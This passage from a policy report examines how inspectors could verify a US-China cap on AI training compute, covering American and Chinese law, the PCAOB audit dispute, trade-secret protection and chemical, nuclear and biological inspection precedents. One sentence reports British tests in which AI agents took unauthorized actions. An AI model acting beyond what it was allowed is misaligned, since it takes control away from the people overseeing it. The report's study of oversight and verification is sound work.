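- a ban on training above the cap, so that a judge could find probable cause to search a hidden site
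- a way for companies to challenge demands for records before they face a penalty, as *Patel* requires
- authority for federal officers to bring international inspectors with them
- terms for permanent sensors, including compensation

The chemical law would need substantive changes to work for AI training. For example, it generally keeps inspectors away from research data unless the treaty requires access, and the records of a training run are research data.

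The Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, 18 months later. In that time, the cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example could complete about 19 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Other countries would therefore have good reason to insist that Congress pass the law before the cap took effect.

### Three proposals in late 2026

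Congress is considering three major proposals on advanced AI. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who would check the companies.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who would check companies | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Independent verification organizations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
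| MONITOR Act | Bill from Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent verification organizations | Government approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House | Government evaluators working inside companies | Government safety standards, and possible limits on the growth of capabilities or inputs |

The SAFE AI Act would give outsiders the closest access. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them. Resident officials have a precedent in the federal inspectors who already work at nuclear power plants and slaughterhouses. But an evaluator at a lab's offices would mainly learn how a model behaves. Someone checking a training cap would also need records from the data center, which often belongs to another company, and would have to look for runs the lab had not disclosed.

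The draft contains something close to a domestic training cap. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, make companies set and obey limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is one of the main inputs. A regulator with that authority would have a reason to collect the figures that an international inspectorate would need.

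The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on private auditors instead. Companies might accept this more readily, but it wouldn't necessarily avoid Fourth Amendment limits. By the reasoning Lu applies to cloud companies, a court could treat auditors as government agents if a law required them to search a company's systems.

None of the checkers in these proposals is an international official. Congress could later pass another law to let foreign inspectors join American evaluators on their visits, much as OPCW staff travel with federal employees. Until then, other countries would have to rely on what the American government chose to tell them.

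The prospects of all three are uncertain. The original FRONTIER Act had supporters from both parties when Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

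Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to come into effect, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed the draft unchanged in early 2027, most measures would not begin until the second half of 2028.

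## Entering private premises under Chinese law

A Chinese company has much less power to refuse its own government than an American company, which can turn inspectors away until the government gets a warrant. If Beijing wanted a data center opened, it could probably arrange that faster than Washington could. The harder legal question is what foreign inspectors would be allowed to see, copy and take home. Koopmanschap and Barten, whose survey covers only technical feasibility, accept that legal and sovereignty problems may block verification before technical limits do.

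### What the government can make a firm do

The National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) lets state security officers on a counterespionage assignment examine a company's electronic equipment and software and take its records. They need approval from the head of a state security office at city level or above, but not from a judge. People and companies questioned in an espionage investigation "may not refuse" to provide truthful information. The National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) also obliges companies to cooperate when the police or security agencies need data for national security, with a fine of up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for refusing.

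These powers exist for security work, and officers could not simply use them to check a training run for a treaty. China would need a law or regulation that made declarations compulsory and gave a regulator the right to enter. It has done this quickly before. The government issued its rules on controlled chemicals in December 1995, more than a year before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, while the United States passed its law more than a year after.

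### What foreigners may be shown

Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval from "the competent authorities". A company that breaks this rule can be fined up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million if the consequences are serious, and can lose its business license. The highest fine for refusing to help a Chinese authority is 500,000 yuan, a tenth as much.

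It is unclear whether an international inspectorate would count as a foreign law enforcement body, but a cautious company would assume it did. Analyzing the records at a trusted cluster inside China might not solve the problem, because the article covers providing data, not just sending it abroad. Readings that a sensor transmitted to an office abroad could also fall under separate export rules for "important data". Industry regulators draw up the lists of important data, according to the Chinese law firm Han Kun.

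State secrets are a broader category. Under the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), they can include matters of science, technology and economic development if a leak might harm national security or interests. This definition does not exclude commercial data centers. The national secrecy administration sets the scope of state secrets, alone or with other central agencies.

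NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) shows the old and new texts side by side. Under the 2010 version, an organization that needed to share state secrets with foreigners had to apply to the relevant central department or provincial government and sign a confidentiality agreement with the recipient. The 2024 version refers only to "relevant state rules", so the law itself no longer specifies which authority a company should ask.

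The revision also covers data that become a state secret only when combined, which could be a serious problem for declarations. The location of one cluster may be harmless, and is often visible in satellite images. But a list of every large cluster, with its chips, power supply and users, would show where China's computing power is concentrated, so officials could classify the list even if no single entry was secret.

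Lawyers disagree about a further category, "work secrets", which are not state secrets but still need protection. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* warns businesses that the law does not clearly define them. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* says the rules apply mainly to government bodies. If so, the rules would matter less to a private lab than to the ministry compiling China's declaration.

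The espionage law covers illegally providing foreigners with any data "related to national security or interests", and NCSC, the US government's counterintelligence center, notes that the law does not define those terms. An engineer who told inspectors about an undeclared training run could be accused of spying. Interviews and whistleblowers would therefore be weak sources of evidence in China unless the treaty and Chinese law both protected the people who spoke.

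Inspectors would need protection too, since state security can stop a suspected spy from leaving the country. Bringing instruments such as a network tap through customs without prior approval could also cause trouble, because the law bans unauthorized possession of "specialized espionage equipment" and the state security ministry decides what qualifies.

### Who could make an exception

None of these laws rules out access completely. Article 36 requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties China has joined, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. A treaty limiting AI training could therefore provide the legal basis for approval. The legislature's Standing Committee ratifies treaties that conflict with existing Chinese law, and it could amend the secrecy and espionage laws at the same time.

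The American law firm Gibson Dunn (2021) noted that the Data Security Law does not identify the "competent authority". A law implementing a training cap should name that authority and state that any disclosure the authority approves is neither a leak nor espionage. Without such a clause, state security could still act against a company that had its regulator's permission.

The decision to admit inspectors would be political. China's secrecy law puts the protection of state secrets under the leadership of the Communist Party, so a regulator's approval would mean little without the support of the Party's top leaders. Access could begin quickly once they agreed, but it could also end quickly, and inspectors shut out of a site would have little hope of a Chinese court ordering the government to readmit them.

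### The dispute over audit papers

The closest precedent comes from accounting. Companies that sell shares in the United States must have their accounts audited, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), created by Congress in 2002, inspects the auditors. Its inspectors read the audit papers, which record what the auditors checked and found. The papers for companies such as Alibaba were in China, and for years the Chinese government refused to let the PCAOB inspect them, citing secrecy and sovereignty.

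A 2013 agreement to share documents in enforcement cases produced little. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, took action against the Chinese affiliates of the big accounting networks for withholding documents, the affiliates answered that Chinese law forbade them to hand the documents over. Four of them settled in 2015 for $500,000 each. China's revised Securities Law, in force since March 2020, then restricted foreign securities investigations more explicitly.

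In December 2020 Congress increased the pressure to allow inspections by passing the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The law required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row, later cut to two. Around 200 Chinese companies were at risk of a ban. On August 26, 2022, the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry.

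Under its terms, the PCAOB alone would choose which accounting firms and audits to inspect, without consulting Chinese officials. Its inspectors could see complete audit papers, keep the information they needed, and question the firms' staff. They could view some personal data but not copy it. The Chinese regulator emphasized instead that the Americans would obtain the papers through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in the interviews. The two accounts are compatible if Chinese officials handled the papers and sat in on interviews but could not veto the PCAOB's choices.

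More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn examining four audits by KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and four by PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December the PCAOB announced that it had received complete access, which removed the immediate threat of a trading ban. Its reports, published in May 2023, identified serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits and three of the PwC audits. In those seven audits, the firms had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions, although that did not prove the companies' accounts were false. Later that year the PCAOB fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million because employees had shared answers to internal training tests.

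Through 2025, the PCAOB did not reverse its finding that it had full access. The arrangement still depends on the threat that produced it, a trading ban, because a new finding of obstruction would restart the two-year countdown.

Beijing gave way within two years of the American law, after negotiation alone had failed for more than a decade. It was evidently able to reconcile full access with its secrecy rules once the consequences of refusing were serious enough. But two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The timing suggests that Beijing was willing to open most companies' papers partly because its most sensitive companies could leave. A training cap could not let firms withdraw clusters from inspection, because those clusters are the ones other countries would worry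 about.

A cluster has to be inspected where it stands, sometimes while it is running, whereas an auditor's papers describe a past year and can go to Hong Kong for inspection. Someone who copied a lab's code and training data could also use them to build a competing model, a risk that most audit papers don't pose.

The threat would also be harder to reproduce. The United States could threaten to close a stock market that Chinese companies wanted to use, but it cannot threaten to withhold its best AI chips from China because it already does. It might have more success offering to relax its export controls in exchange for inspections. Beijing would value that offer less as Huawei made more chips, and for as long as smuggled chips kept arriving.

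### Chemical and nuclear inspectors in China

China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. By its government's count, international inspectors have since made several hundred visits to Chinese sites, including ordinary chemical plants. This is better evidence that China would accept routine AI inspections than the audit agreement is, because the inspectors enter working industrial sites and the treaty doesn't depend on a special threat against China. It doesn't show how Beijing would respond to a request to inspect an undeclared building, because no country is known to have demanded a challenge inspection under the convention, in China or anywhere else.

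China's nuclear arrangement is much weaker. As a recognized nuclear power, China does not have to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under an agreement in force since 1989, it offers a list of civilian facilities, and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. The agency has visited only a few, including a uranium enrichment plant in Shaanxi that uses Russian centrifuges. So foreign inspectors have entered Chinese sites with very sensitive technology, but only sites that Beijing had listed. The United States has a similar agreement. Copying these agreements for AI would let both governments leave out the most important clusters.

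During the 1990s negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, China also objected to letting one country's intelligence trigger a challenge inspection, and wanted the treaty's executive council to approve each request. The treaty requires 30 of the council's 51 members to agree. American officials who request an inspection based on satellite images of a suspected Chinese cluster should expect the same objection.

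### Which agency would deal with the inspectors

China's securities regulator and finance ministry could negotiate over audits because they regulated the auditors. No Chinese agency has comparable authority over the most advanced AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who understand the models have little power and the powerful agencies lack technical knowledge. The paper is about AI safety talks in general, but an inspectorate would have the same difficulty.

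| Chinese body | Main role | What it could offer an inspectorate | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Regulates online content, data and algorithms | Registration records and security assessments for generative AI services | Covers services more than training runs |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards | Influence over computing infrastructure; experience with chemical inspections | Also promotes the industry |
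| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning and data center policy | Plans for large sites | Not mainly a technical agency |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research policy and funding | Contacts with research institutes | Little control over commercial clusters |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | International negotiations | A diplomatic channel | Cannot direct the other ministries |
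| Ministries of State Security and Public Security | Intelligence, policing and cybersecurity | Power to investigate companies | Inspectors would be a security risk to them |

The industry ministry looks like the most practical host because it houses the national office for the chemical weapons treaty and oversees the agency that deals with the IAEA. It would still need the planning commission's knowledge of sites and written consent from the security services. The foreign ministry would probably lead the negotiations, but it lacks the rank and budget to direct the agencies that manage AI, according to Asia Society.

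Engineers could come from the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and does not test models itself. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on a US trade blacklist since 2025, which would complicate joint work with Americans.

### How private a private firm is

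Alibaba and ByteDance have private shareholders, and Huawei describes itself as owned by its employees. All three are private companies by the American definition. But Chinese company law requires firms to accommodate Communist Party organizations. In 2021, a state-backed fund also bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained a seat on its board. Other large owners of computing power, such as China Mobile, belong to the state outright.

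These ties would help the government enforce a cap. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to start, and the company did not fight them in court. An American firm in that position would probably have sued. But the ties also make a company's confirmation of an official declaration less independent, which limits how far other states can rely on it.

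Chinese companies do resist, though usually less openly. Asia Society reports that firms resisted early official attempts to inventory corporate data because they wanted to protect valuable information. A cluster declaration is a similar inventory, so firms may resist it too. A local government that depends on a data center for investment and prestige may side with the owner. Beijing would probably have to send its own inspectors, as it did when local officials protected polluting factories.

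### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a July speech in which President Xi Jinping warned about loss of control over AI and called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". Xi also wanted a global framework based on consensus. These goals are general, and a government can support them without letting foreigners into data centers.

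The September agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel was similarly cautious. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes lines from each government's statement, and none of them mention verification. The governments do not even use the same name for the subject, which the White House calls "Super Intelligence" and Beijing calls AI.

Chinese scholars have gone somewhat further. Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes using the dialogue to manage shared risks and build technical confidence. The article, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, calls for the two countries to work together on AI safety. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, by Xiao's colleague Dong (2026), responds to British tests in which AI agents took unauthorized actions. Dong's demand for evidence that a model is safe also applies to whether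 a country has obeyed a cap, though the two require different proof.

The most direct Chinese contribution is a joint paper by Shih and colleagues, which the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, published on November 24, 2026. Its twelve authors include scholars from both countries. They first turn broad policy goals into specific, checkable claims, then discuss verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. These categories roughly match the inspections, cryptographic methods and hardware measurements that other researchers have proposed. Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust, which matters because neither is likely to accept a sensor designed only by the other.

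The paper grew out of an established network. One of its Chinese authors, Lu Chuanying, also contributed to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua report on AI in China and the United States. The report records 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019 between Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The participants have also produced studies of each side's AI vocabulary. People in this network could help draft an inspection agreement, but they cannot commit the Chinese government to one.

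Reciprocity may be the hardest part to negotiate. According to Asia Society, Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can properly assess an AI system's safety without access to it, and officials in Washington can easily hear this as a request for American technology. Beijing could likewise complain that American inspectors at Huawei were seeking Chinese technology. Since Article 36 refers to equality and reciprocity, Chinese negotiators would have a legal argument for refusing any access that their own inspectors did not receive in Texas or Tennessee.

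## Trade secrets and how much inspectors may see

Even with legal access to a data center, inspectors would need rules on what they may look at. An inspector who understood a frontier lab's records well enough to check them could probably also help a competitor. Firms and governments would therefore want to restrict what inspectors see, but each restriction would make violations easier to hide.

### What a firm would want to hide

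| Information | Who else would want it | Needed to check a training cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the parameters) | Rival labs, foreign governments, criminals | Only to re-run part of the training |
| Code and training methods | Rival labs | Only to re-run part of the training |
| Training data | Rival labs, and people who might sue over its use | To re-run training or check the number of tokens |
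| Customers' files and prompts | Customers' competitors, intelligence agencies | Rarely, though network taps might capture them |
| Security weaknesses | Hackers, spies, saboteurs | No, but inspectors might notice them |
| Training compute, parameters and tokens | Rival labs, investors | Yes |

Some of these secrets are easier to steal than others. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of a model the size of Llama 3 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, so stealing them would require a storage device or a network connection. A useful training method might fit on one page, and an inspector could remember it.

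The compute total is sensitive because it helps rivals estimate what a model cost and how large it is. But it reveals less than the parameter and token counts used to calculate it. A run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP could mean 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, or twice the parameters and half the tokens. If inspectors could confirm the total without publishing the two counts, the lab could keep secret how it divided its compute between model size and training data.

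### Trade secrets, state secrets and embarrassment

American and Chinese law both broadly define a trade secret as information that has commercial value because it is not public, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Showing a trade secret to an inspector who has a duty of confidentiality need not end its legal protection, but publishing it does. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government could owe a company compensation for disclosing data submitted under a promise of confidentiality. The Court found that no compensation was owed for data submitted after the law had warned companies about disclosure, so an AI law would need to state in advance what inspectors may pass on.

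A national-security secret is one that a government has decided to protect, whatever its commercial value. A file can be both a trade secret and a national-security secret, such as the weights of a model that a lab has adapted for military hacking. Compensation might satisfy a firm that lost a trade secret, but a government protecting a national-security secret would be more likely to refuse access altogether. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centers away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors can watch the data centers closely without seeing the military sites. Baker and colleagues, citing earlier work on arms control, note that governments have historically worried more about leaks that threaten their security than about the loss of trade secrets.

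Firms also want to hide things that are merely embarrassing, such as an expensive failed training run or chips that sat idle for months, and would be tempted to call these trade secrets too. Some of these records could also lead to lawsuits or fines, so even a firm that has obeyed the cap has a reason to resist an inspection.

The U.S. Code bars employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration from accompanying international inspectors on chemical inspections, presumably so that a treaty visit can't become a search for pollution or safety violations. An AI law could similarly keep copyright, tax and antitrust investigators off the inspection team.

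### Why convincing access is useful to a spy

Suppose a lab declares a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP under a cap of 10²⁶. Inspectors who only read the declaration would learn almost nothing secret, but they would have no reason to believe it. With the chip owner's records, they could check the number of chips and hours, but a spy could use the same records to learn roughly how the lab divides its computing power. Re-running parts of the training would be much more convincing, but it requires the code, data and weights, which a spy would most want.

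The conflict is milder for a cap per cluster, because counting chips and tracing cables doesn't reveal how a model works. Negotiators who chose that cap would give up some precision about training but avoid most of the argument over trade secrets.

Collecting secrets creates a risk even if every inspector is honest. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate limits could concentrate information and power. An inspectorate with copies of several labs' code would be a better target for hackers than any single lab. It would be safer not to collect the code, or to keep it at the site where inspectors examined it.

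### Whole-lab inspection

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) describes whole-lab inspection, the widest access anyone has proposed. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's frontier labs and data centers. They could read internal messages, work logs, code, and records of computer use, but not change them. They could also question employees, examine hardware, and use AI agents to search the records for possible violations.

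This would need no new technology. AI Frontiers points out that labs already log their experiments, and says most labs record employees' screens and keystrokes. To hide a large run, a lab would have to falsify several sets of records consistently and rely on many people to keep quiet. Inspectors could also enforce more detailed rules than a training cap, such as limits on how long AI agents may do AI research unsupervised.

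An obvious objection to inspections is that they would show each country's best technology to its main rival. AI Frontiers argues that this would change little because the secrets already leak. Researchers change employers, publish papers and discuss breakthroughs on company-wide messaging systems. A foreign government can bribe or threaten employees, hack the network, or plant spyware in hardware before the lab receives it. A country that tried to race ahead would therefore soon lose its secrets even without inspections.

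*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites research by RAND, an American research institute, that rates AI companies' security on a scale of one to five. At the time, no company had reached level three, at which its security would probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. Stopping a capable government requires a higher level.

Secrets can also lose their value quickly without any theft. Before releasing its first reasoning model, OpenAI told US officials that it thought it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, according to The Washington Times (2025). Five months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek had worked out how to reproduce the advance.

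But this argument doesn't show that legal access would do labs little harm. A thief usually gets only part of what a lab knows, and may not be able to tell which files are current or which experiments failed. An inspector with full access would see all of the lab's records as they were created, and could ask engineers to explain them. Even a five-month lead is valuable when the largest training runs take only a few months.

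Theft is also illegal, which limits it. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centers. A lab that discovers a theft can dismiss the thief, call the police and close the gap in its security. It could do none of these things about an inspector who read a file with permission and remembered it. Spying would also continue after inspections began, so the inspectors' legal access would add to the leakage.

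A training cap would make some trade secrets more valuable. If no lab may use more than a fixed amount of computation, the lab with the best training methods gets the strongest model. The country with better methods would therefore lose more from mutual inspection, even if both countries had the same inspection rights. American officials would probably assume that the United States was ahead.

Under nuclear treaties, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases to count warheads, but the host could cover the warheads so that inspectors didn't see their design. AI Frontiers compares whole-lab inspection to these visits, although the inspectors had much less access than whole-lab inspection would give. The treaties are better evidence for restricted inspection than for opening a lab's internal messages to a rival.

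Whole-lab inspection might still be justified if both governments were frightened enough of what the labs were building, because it could start before any of the new instruments were ready. Even then, most of it would be unnecessary for verifying a training cap. Inspectors could answer most of their questions from records of which jobs ran on which chips, and would need employees' messages mainly when those records looked false.

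### Managed access

Managed access means inspection under agreed restrictions that let inspectors answer their question without seeing unrelated secrets. Under IAEA rules, a government can request managed access to protect commercially sensitive information, among other reasons. But the restrictions must still let inspectors do what is necessary to provide "credible assurance" that nothing undeclared is present.

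At a data center, this might mean that the operator switches off screens, covers equipment labels that identify customers, and escorts inspectors along an agreed route. The inspectors choose which rows of machines to examine. They count the chips, compare serial numbers with the declaration, and check that nobody has tampered with the seals on their sensors. If they need a job record, an employee retrieves it while they watch, with the customer's name and the code hidden.

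The two sides will sometimes disagree about whether a restriction is reasonable. An honest firm might cover something for commercial reasons that a cheating firm would cover to hide evidence. In certain cases, the IAEA's rules require a government that can't provide access to make every reasonable effort to answer the question another way. A lab that refused to open a room, for example, could let inspectors measure the room's power supply and count the cables going in.

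Delaying inspectors' access to detailed records could also be useful. If a training method loses most of its value within six months, a lab could report its chip-hours immediately and hand over detailed records half a year later. Those records would arrive too late to stop a prohibited run, since the whole 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. But a false declaration would be riskier, because the lab would know that a more thorough check was coming.

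Treaties also require inspectors to keep secrets. A nuclear inspection agreement published by the UK government (2024) cites the IAEA's duty to take "every precaution" to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses similar language and adds criminal penalties for staff who leak.

Such penalties would probably deter an inspector who hoped to sell a secret more than one working for a government, who could go home to officials unwilling to prosecute. Inspectors also usually have some legal immunity, which they need so that a host government can't arrest them for finding a violation.

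The draft treaty also fails to protect firms fully in another way. It lists monitoring data and inspection results among the information that would support the American and Chinese governments' own verification efforts. If those results included a lab's code or methods, the rival government could receive them without a leak. The treaty would need to limit what inspection reports contain as well as who may read them.

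### Instruments that release only a verdict

The most restrictive approach, as in the trusted cluster described earlier, is to have a machine examine the secrets and report to inspectors only whether the firm has complied. Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification* that this is appealing because human inspectors remember things they didn't need to see, whereas both sides can check a program line by line to confirm that it releases only the agreed answer.

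Giving inspectors only pass-or-fail answers protects model weights well. Each answer reveals at most one bit, and a model of 810 gigabytes contains about 6.5 trillion bits, so even a million checks could reveal at most about one part in 6.5 million of the model.

Training methods are harder to protect, because a few well-chosen questions can reveal an important number. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the range of possibilities, so 20 answers can locate a number to within one part in a million. An inspector who could ask anything might use "compliance checks" to work out the settings of a training run. Both sides should therefore agree on the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors may ask them.

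Inspectors may have secrets too, such as the details of their tests. Harack notes that a developer who knew these details could prepare its model to pass without following the intent of the rule. For a training cap, the random choice of segments to re-run, described earlier, already guards against this.

Harack thinks current confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but not for extremely sensitive data that a great power is determined to obtain. Frontier models are hard to classify this way because they are commercial products that foreign governments also want. A US or Chinese lab could reasonably use the technology for a voluntary safety test but refuse to rely on it in a room that the other country's engineers had helped build.

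Scher and Thiergart suggest that AI systems might eventually review sensitive records for inspectors. An AI reviewer could read a lab's messages, report whether they mentioned an undeclared training run, and then be deleted. This would combine some of the breadth of whole-lab inspection with the secrecy of a sealed machine. However, both governments would have to trust the same AI system, including its ability to resist manipulation by the lab under review.

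If the machine reports only that the firm failed, the firm will want to know why, and other governments will want more detail before they accuse anyone. Inspectors would then need managed access, and perhaps a closer look at part of the lab. It makes sense to start with the least intrusive check and go further only when the result is unsatisfactory, provided that the treaty makes the next step compulsory.

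### Chemical plants and compensation for lost secrets

The American chemical weapons law has unusually detailed protections for businesses. An FBI agent accompanies almost every inspection team. Unless the treaty requires access, inspectors may not see research, financial, pricing, personnel or patent data, or any sales and marketing data other than shipment data. The President can reject an individual inspector as a risk to national security or economic well-being, and no court may review the decision.

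The U.S. Congress' *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* also provides for agreements with individual plants. These agreements list the areas, computers and records that inspectors may and may not examine, and plant owners can ask to help prepare for the negotiations. Such agreements would work well for AI, because a clear list is easier to follow than a general promise to respect secrets. At a site like Abilene, the building's operator, the chips' owner and the tenant would all need a say in the list.

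The ban on examining research data would work badly in an AI treaty because it would cover the records of a training run. Inspectors at a chemical plant can learn a lot from the chemicals and equipment, but at an AI lab, those records may be the only evidence of how much computation went into a model. The treaty would therefore have to explicitly require access to some of them.

Under the U.S. Code, samples that inspectors collect in the United States may not go to a foreign laboratory for analysis. The equivalent for AI would be to analyze an AI company's files at a trusted cluster in the company's own country. China also restricts giving data to foreign authorities, so this arrangement might suit both governments.

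A company that loses a trade secret through an inspection can sue the US government for compensation, and the government may not invoke its usual immunity. The company must first give a year's notice, during which the government tries diplomacy and other remedies. If the company then presents enough evidence to support a claim that an inspector took or disclosed the secret without authorization, the government must disprove the claim. The court considers, among other things, whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection.

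That last test would work poorly for AI. Labs often reproduce one another's advances within months without inspections, so the appearance of a similar method would be weak evidence that an inspector leaked it. Since the government would have to disprove a plausible claim, it might pay for discoveries that a rival had made honestly. The payments could also be enormous, and they would not restore a lab's lead.

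The act also punishes foreigners. An inspector whose leak makes the United States liable faces sanctions for at least ten years, as does a foreign company that knowingly helped. A foreign government that knowingly helped faces at least five years of sanctions, including a ban on buying American arms, although the President can waive them. The arms ban would have little effect on China, since the United States already refuses to sell it weapons.

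### Uranium enrichment plants

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem at plants that enrich uranium. Many of these plants use centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that increase the share of the type of uranium needed for reactor fuel. The same machines can make material for a bomb if an operator connects them differently. Inspectors have to rule this out without learning the centrifuges' design, which is a trade secret and could help someone build a hidden plant.

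To check uranium enrichment plants while protecting trade secrets, inspectors use "limited-frequency unannounced access". They typically enter the centrifuge halls 4 to 14 times a year, at times the country can't predict, according to *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009). They usually ask to be inside within two hours of notifying the authorities. They look for rearranged pipes and undeclared equipment, take radiation measurements, and wipe surfaces to collect traces of highly enriched uranium.

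The inspectors do not need to see the rotors, bearings or other internal parts. They compare the hall with reference photographs to detect changes, but the photographs normally stay at the plant in an enclosure that the IAEA and the national authorities seal together. The rules also allow inspectors to sample the uranium inside the hall, though Durst and colleagues report that operators seldom permit this. Inspectors usually take samples at other locations and wipe surfaces instead.

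A similar arrangement would work well for data center hardware. Inspectors could arrive at short notice, count the chips and compare the network cabling with photographs kept under joint seal. An operator couldn't remove 5,000 chips or rewire a large cluster in two hours. Durst and colleagues advise designers to label pipes and keep them visible so that inspectors can trace them. Companies building data centers could do the same with cables, which would be much cheaper than rebuilding the halls later.

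The method would be far less effective against a prohibited training run, because the same chips and cables can run a permitted job one day and a prohibited one the next, whereas making bomb material usually requires changes to the pipes and leaves traces on surfaces. In the earlier example, 5,000 diverted chips needed 58 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. If inspectors visited on four random days a year, the chance of at least one visit during the run would be about 50%, rising to about 91% with 14 visits. But an inspector in the hall couldn't see what the chips were computing, and the operator could pause the run during the two hours' notice, so permanent sensors would still be necessary.

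The politics were also easier, because the countries that negotiated the arrangement in the early 1980s, including the United States, Britain, West Germany and Japan, owned the technology and were on friendly terms. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have to protect the trade secrets of each country's labs from the other's inspectors.

### Drug companies and the biological weapons protocol

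The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. In 1992, after evidence emerged of a huge secret Soviet program, the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's biological sites. In 1994, Russian officials visited American sites, including facilities of the drug company Pfizer. The visits left American drug companies worried that inspections would expose their secrets while doing little to detect weapons.

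Negotiators spent the second half of the 1990s drafting a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. Belfield recounts that American drug companies lobbied against it over trade secrets and urges the designers of data center inspections to avoid the same outcome. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator said it would put confidential business information and national security at risk without improving the ability to verify compliance.

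The companies' opposition was probably not the only cause. The American government also wanted to protect its biodefense research, and it had a serious argument that the inspections wouldn't work. Much of the equipment used to make vaccines can also make biological weapons, so an inspector might learn a company's methods and still be unable to tell what it had recently made.

AI resembles the drug industry in two ways. Chips, like drug-making equipment, can switch between permitted and prohibited work, and a lab's most valuable product can be copied, much as a drug company's proprietary strain can be grown from a few stolen cells. A weak inspection system would therefore draw the same two complaints, that it revealed too many trade secrets and that it did too little to prove compliance. AI is easier to inspect in one way, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a large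 power supply, while a dangerous germ can be grown in a small laboratory.

The chemical industry strongly supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the law that followed let companies help prepare the inspection agreements for their own plants. AI companies could help in a similar way by testing inspections at a few sites before governments settled the text of an AI treaty. The trials would show which records inspectors needed, and a firm that objected to showing a file would have to propose another way to answer the inspectors' question.

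## What host governments know and can report

An inspectorate would get most of its information from governments, which would get it from companies. As of December 2026, no federal law requires an American lab to tell the US government how much computation it used to train a model, although European law requires many of the same labs to report this to the EU.

### One number on its way to the inspectorate

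Suppose a lab rents chips and uses 76 million chip-hours on a training run capped at 10²⁶ FLOP. At the chip speed assumed earlier and 40% utilization, the run uses 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which exceeds the cap. If the lab's engineers estimate utilization at 35%, the total falls to 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the lab reports that it complied. The engineers might believe their estimate, because utilization varies during a run and people can disagree about whether to count work lost to hardware failures.

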